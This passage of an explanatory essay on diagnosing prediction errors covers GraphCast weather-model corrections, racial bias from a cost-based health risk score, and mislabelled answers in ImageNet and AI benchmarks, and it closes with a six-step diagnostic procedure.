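4. Extend the forecast by three days and continue from the adjusted state, until the forecast covers 14 days.

Starting with short forecasts makes the search easier, because the gradient becomes more complicated as the forecast gets longer.

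They made these adjustments for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020. The adjustments reduced the squared error at day ten by 86 percent on average, and never by less than 77 percent. This method can't be used to forecast, because the adjustments use the weather that came afterwards.

Some evidence suggested that the adjustments corrected real inaccuracies in ERA5. They were about as large as the typical inaccuracy of such estimates. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements also suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this circulation. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced errors by only 1 to 2 percent, so most of the improvement came from changes specific to each start time.

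If the adjusted starting states were closer to the real atmosphere, they should also help other models. Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a very different design. Its average improvement peaked at 21 percent on day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on the same day, and some of its forecasts got worse. The adjustments therefore seemed to correct the starting state and also compensate for GraphCast's own faults.

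The comparison puts the adjustments at a slight disadvantage. Pangu-Weather uses the state of the atmosphere at one time instead of two, doesn't use vertical winds, and has a finer grid, so it received only part of the adjusted state, and that part had to be converted to its grid. These mismatches may explain some of the difference between 62 and 21 percent.

### Two corrections that fit equally well

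A good fit need not reveal the source of an error. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's wind speed by doubling today's. Today's recorded speed is 10, so the forecast is 20, but tomorrow's speed turns out to be 18. Changing the recorded speed to 9 removes the error, but so does keeping it at 10 and changing the multiplier to 1.8. The forecast and the outcome can't show which correction is right.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, found the same ambiguity in GraphCast. This time they also adjusted the model's weights, using a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each grid of weights W as it is and adds a correction:

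W_new = W + (α/√r) BA

B is a grid with r columns, A is a grid with r rows, and α is a constant. If W has 500 rows and 500 columns, it contains 250,000 numbers, but a correction with r = 1 needs only 1,000.

Across 36 start times in 2017, weight corrections with r = 1 reduced the error at day ten by 86 percent, about as much as adjusting the starting state. These corrections used 90,112 adjustable numbers, about 0.25 percent of GraphCast's total. Averaged over all ten days, adjusting the starting state reduced the error by 79 percent, adjusting the weights (with r = 2) by 76 percent, and adjusting both by 80 percent.

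Making one correction gave almost the same result as correcting both the weights and the starting state, which suggests that the two corrections were largely removing the same error. To test how far the error could be attributed to either one, Vonich and Hakim penalised large changes to one more heavily than large changes to the other, and varied the balance. The typical error in a standard measure of pressure patterns fell by 74 percent with almost all of the correction in the weights, by 77 percent with almost all of it in the starting state, and by about 80 percent with an even balance. The source of the error therefore cannot be identified from GraphCast's fit to the later weather.

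The researchers expected Pangu-Weather to benefit most from a starting state produced by splitting the correction between that state and GraphCast's weights, because the weights could then absorb GraphCast's own faults. Instead, Pangu-Weather's improvement rose steadily from zero to 13 percent as more of the correction went into the starting state. Allowing the weights to change was not enough to separate GraphCast's faults from errors in the starting state.

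This problem also arose in weather forecasting. In the 1990s, forecasters used gradients to search for the changes to a starting state that would most reduce the forecast error two days later, and called the results "key analysis errors". According to Vonich and Hakim's history, a 2005 study found that different measures of forecast error produced markedly different changes, which improved the forecasts by similar amounts. The changes also often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse, which suggests that they may not have been correcting real errors in the starting state.

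### Using a second model as a check

To separate the sources, Vonich and Hakim let Pangu-Weather decide which changes to the starting state to keep. Their procedure repeats the following steps.

1. Compute GraphCast's gradients for both the starting state and the weights.
2. Propose a change to the starting state, and run both models for ten days from the changed state.
3. If both forecasts improve, keep the change.
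4. If only GraphCast's forecast improves, discard the change and adjust GraphCast's weights instead.
5. If GraphCast's forecast doesn't improve, change nothing, even if Pangu-Weather's does.

Pangu-Weather never receives the adjusted weights. A change that helps both models is more likely to bring the starting state closer to the real atmosphere, while one that helps only GraphCast is more likely to compensate for a fault in GraphCast.

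One set of 200 rounds fitted the first five days of GraphCast's forecast, and a second set of 200 fitted all ten. In the first set, 17 percent of the proposed changes were made to the starting state and 45 percent led to a change in the weights. In the second, these shares fell to 10 and 22 percent, and most proposals changed nothing.

The table shows the average reduction in forecast error for the same measure of pressure patterns.

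| Correction | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, without the check | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with the check | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state and weights, with the check | 75% | Not applicable |

The gap between the two models' gains from the adjusted starting state fell from about 64 percentage points to about 10. GraphCast lost most of its gain from the starting state, but adding the adjusted weights restored nearly all of it. Much of what was attributed to the starting state in the unchecked adjustments could therefore be attributed to the weights instead.

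In the wind example, suppose a second model multiplies today's speed by 1.9, so it forecasts 19 from a speed of 10. Lowering the speed towards 9 improves both models' forecasts at first, but below about 9.47 the second model's forecast gets worse. The check stops there, and the first model's multiplier has to be lowered from 2 to 1.9 to remove the rest of its error.

This would be the right answer if the true speed were 9.47, but the check can't establish that it is. If the second model had also doubled today's speed, every step down to 9 would have passed, and a fault shared by both models would have ended up in the starting state.

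Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both learned from ERA5, so they could easily share its faults. ERA5 is itself an estimate, and where observations are sparse, it can contain systematic faults from the physics-based model used to produce it. Matching later ERA5 states more closely could therefore mean reproducing those faults more accurately. In their earlier study, Vonich and Hakim repeated 12 cases using another reanalysis, MERRA-2, as both the starting state and the outcome, and got similar or slightly larger improvements. This makes it less likely that the improvements depend on something peculiar to ERA5, but it doesn't show that the adjusted states are closer to the real atmosphere.

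The narrower gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Pangu-Weather had already been used to choose the adjustments on the same ten days of weather. A third model would be a better test. On half of the dates, the unchecked adjustments would also have improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts more than the checked ones if the search had stopped at the best point.

The adjusted weights don't explain GraphCast's faults any more clearly. When applied to the original starting state, they improved the forecast by 7 percent on day one but made it 9 percent worse on day five. They may reflect a fault that appears only in certain weather, or they may just fit the ten days they were adjusted to match.

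Overfitting is a risk for all these corrections. When Vonich and Hakim fitted separate weight changes for each day, the error over ten days fell by 87 percent, but the model also had even more ways to match one particular stretch of weather. They now doubt their earlier conclusion that good hindcasts beyond 30 days show that the atmosphere itself is predictable that far ahead. They recommend comparing the adjusted starting states with independent observations and trying them in more models to check whether they are more accurate.

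### When the record measures something else

In the weather studies, the outcome was at least an estimate of the right quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a health-care system whose developers had trained it to predict a different quantity from the one its users cared about.

US hospitals and insurers used the system to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital with their health. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

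The system predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients averaged $1,801 a year less than on white patients. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in doctors, and discrimination.

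To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A perfect surrogate would not have revealed this fault. Suppose an analyst found a short formula that gave exactly the system's score for every patient. It would correctly describe how the system predicts costs from the previous year's insurance claims. Race would not appear in it, because the system did not use race as an input. Comparing the formula with actual costs, as in the previous section, would show roughly the same pattern for both groups. In the identity above, y − f(x) is small on average and the trouble is in y* − t, the difference between what care costs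 and what the patient needs. (The model's contribution, t − f(x*), then largely cancels it.)

An analyst who already suspected that costs were a poor measure of need might have noticed how much the formula relied on past spending. To confirm the suspicion, the analyst would still have needed information about health that was in neither the scores nor the cost records.

To test the role of the target, the researchers trained new models in the same way to predict three different things. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21 percent when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. Since only the target changed, this is good evidence that the choice of target caused much of the difference.

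The system's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with costs, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Health is hard to measure too. Someone who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so a count of diagnoses could understate the needs of people with poor access to care. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are useful because they don't depend on a diagnosis, although they exist only for people who were tested.

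The same question arises for COMPAS, whose scores the previous section compared with new arrests. An arrest depends both on what a person does and on what the police notice and act on. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that measured crime also reflects greater scrutiny of some groups. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, arrest records overstate Black defendants' reoffending relative to white defendants'. COMPAS's scores for Black defendants, already too high relative to later arrests, would then be even higher relative to their conduct. If offences in some communities more often go unreported, the bias could run the other way. Arrest records alone can't show which is the case, so comparing the scores with them gives stronger evidence of an error in predicting arrests than of one in predicting reoffending.

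### Wrong answers in the answer key

Even when a test measures the right thing, its recorded answers can be wrong. These mistakes are especially common among the cases that models fail.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection in which each image has one label naming an object in it. People have since annotated the whole set again, and by their annotations 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong. That share is 61 percent among the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got "wrong", excluding those the annotators could not judge.

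These figures imply that no classifier matched the label on about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images, compared with less than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones. Any of the 66 models can match a correct label by classifying the image correctly, but it can match a wrong label only if it happens to make the same mistake.

Another 26 percent of the shared failures had a correct label but contained several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named a different object in the image. Only 11 percent were correctly labelled images of a single object for which no classifier named anything present. These images are the most useful for finding a weakness common to all 66 classifiers, because the errors in the full set mostly reflect how the images were labelled.

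The new annotations aren't perfect either. An earlier project checked the labels in a different way, and for 14 percent of images the two disagree about whether the original label is right. But the result holds with either set of annotations, since the earlier project's show that 69 percent of the shared failures have wrong labels.

Tests of language models have similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a software fault, and an automatic test determines whether it succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems, out of 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4 percent of the problems reviewed had serious flaws in the test or the description. One test required a specific function name that the description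 never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial solution passes. A review of failures alone will miss most of these, because the model's error is recorded as a success.

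Mathematics and science questions can also be faulty, even though many have a definite answer. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal flaws in about a third of the problems in a test of advanced mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after a human review, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. With no change to the models themselves, the accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items with a faulty question or answer.

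Statistical methods can help reviewers decide which answers to check first. Models that do better overall should usually be more likely to answer a sound question correctly, so a question on which they do worse than weaker models may be faulty. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used patterns in models' answers to flag possible benchmark mistakes. Of the flagged items, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, also used response patterns to direct experts to possibly faulty questions in nine tests, and up to 84 percent of the flagged questions were faulty.

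These methods can only suggest where to look, because the models may all be wrong for the same reason. A second test that gives the same answer may not be independent evidence either. Land notes that developers often build new tests from old ones and copy the old tests' mistakes.

### A procedure for diagnosis

The following procedure starts with the checks that take less work. Examining the record comes before looking for a cause, since there may be no error to explain.

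1. Reproduce the failure. Run the same version of the model on the stored input. If its answers vary, run it many times and count how often it fails. If the network now forecasts 40 for the borrower, the original 90 may have come from an older version or a fault in the surrounding software.

2. Recheck the record. Find out how someone obtained the outcome, whether it is accurate, and whether it measures what the model's users want to know. The bank could look for a misplaced payment, then check whether the borrower paid more after the ledger closed. Reviewers should reach their own answer before seeing the model's. They should also check some of the model's apparent successes, because correcting only its failures can make it look better than it is.

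3. Remeasure the inputs. Go back to the original source, such as the employer or a weather station, and run the model again with the corrected values. Adjusting an input until the output matches the outcome is not a remeasurement. GraphCast's adjusted starting states were fitted to the very weather that the forecasts had missed, so their success could not show that the original states were inaccurate.

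4. Change one suspected source at a time. Record how much of the gap each change removes, starting from the same original setup, and then try the changes together in case they interact. Don't stop at the first change that works. Either the starting state or the weights could remove most of GraphCast's error, and an analyst who had tried only one would probably have blamed it. If the model is still the most likely source, the tests of a proposed cause described earlier can help find the part responsible.

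5. Use an independent model or instrument. A different design is not enough if both models learned from the same records. A useful check has different weaknesses from the original, as blood tests do from cost records and weather balloons may from a reanalysis. Decide beforehand which result would count against the proposed source.

6. Confirm the diagnosis on new cases. Choose cases that played no part in finding it, and include some that the model gets right. Vonich and Hakim's first study, of a single heatwave in 2021, found that GraphCast's adjusted starting state helped Pangu-Weather about as much as GraphCast. This suggested that GraphCast's own faults mattered little, but their later tests on 732 start times pointed the other way.
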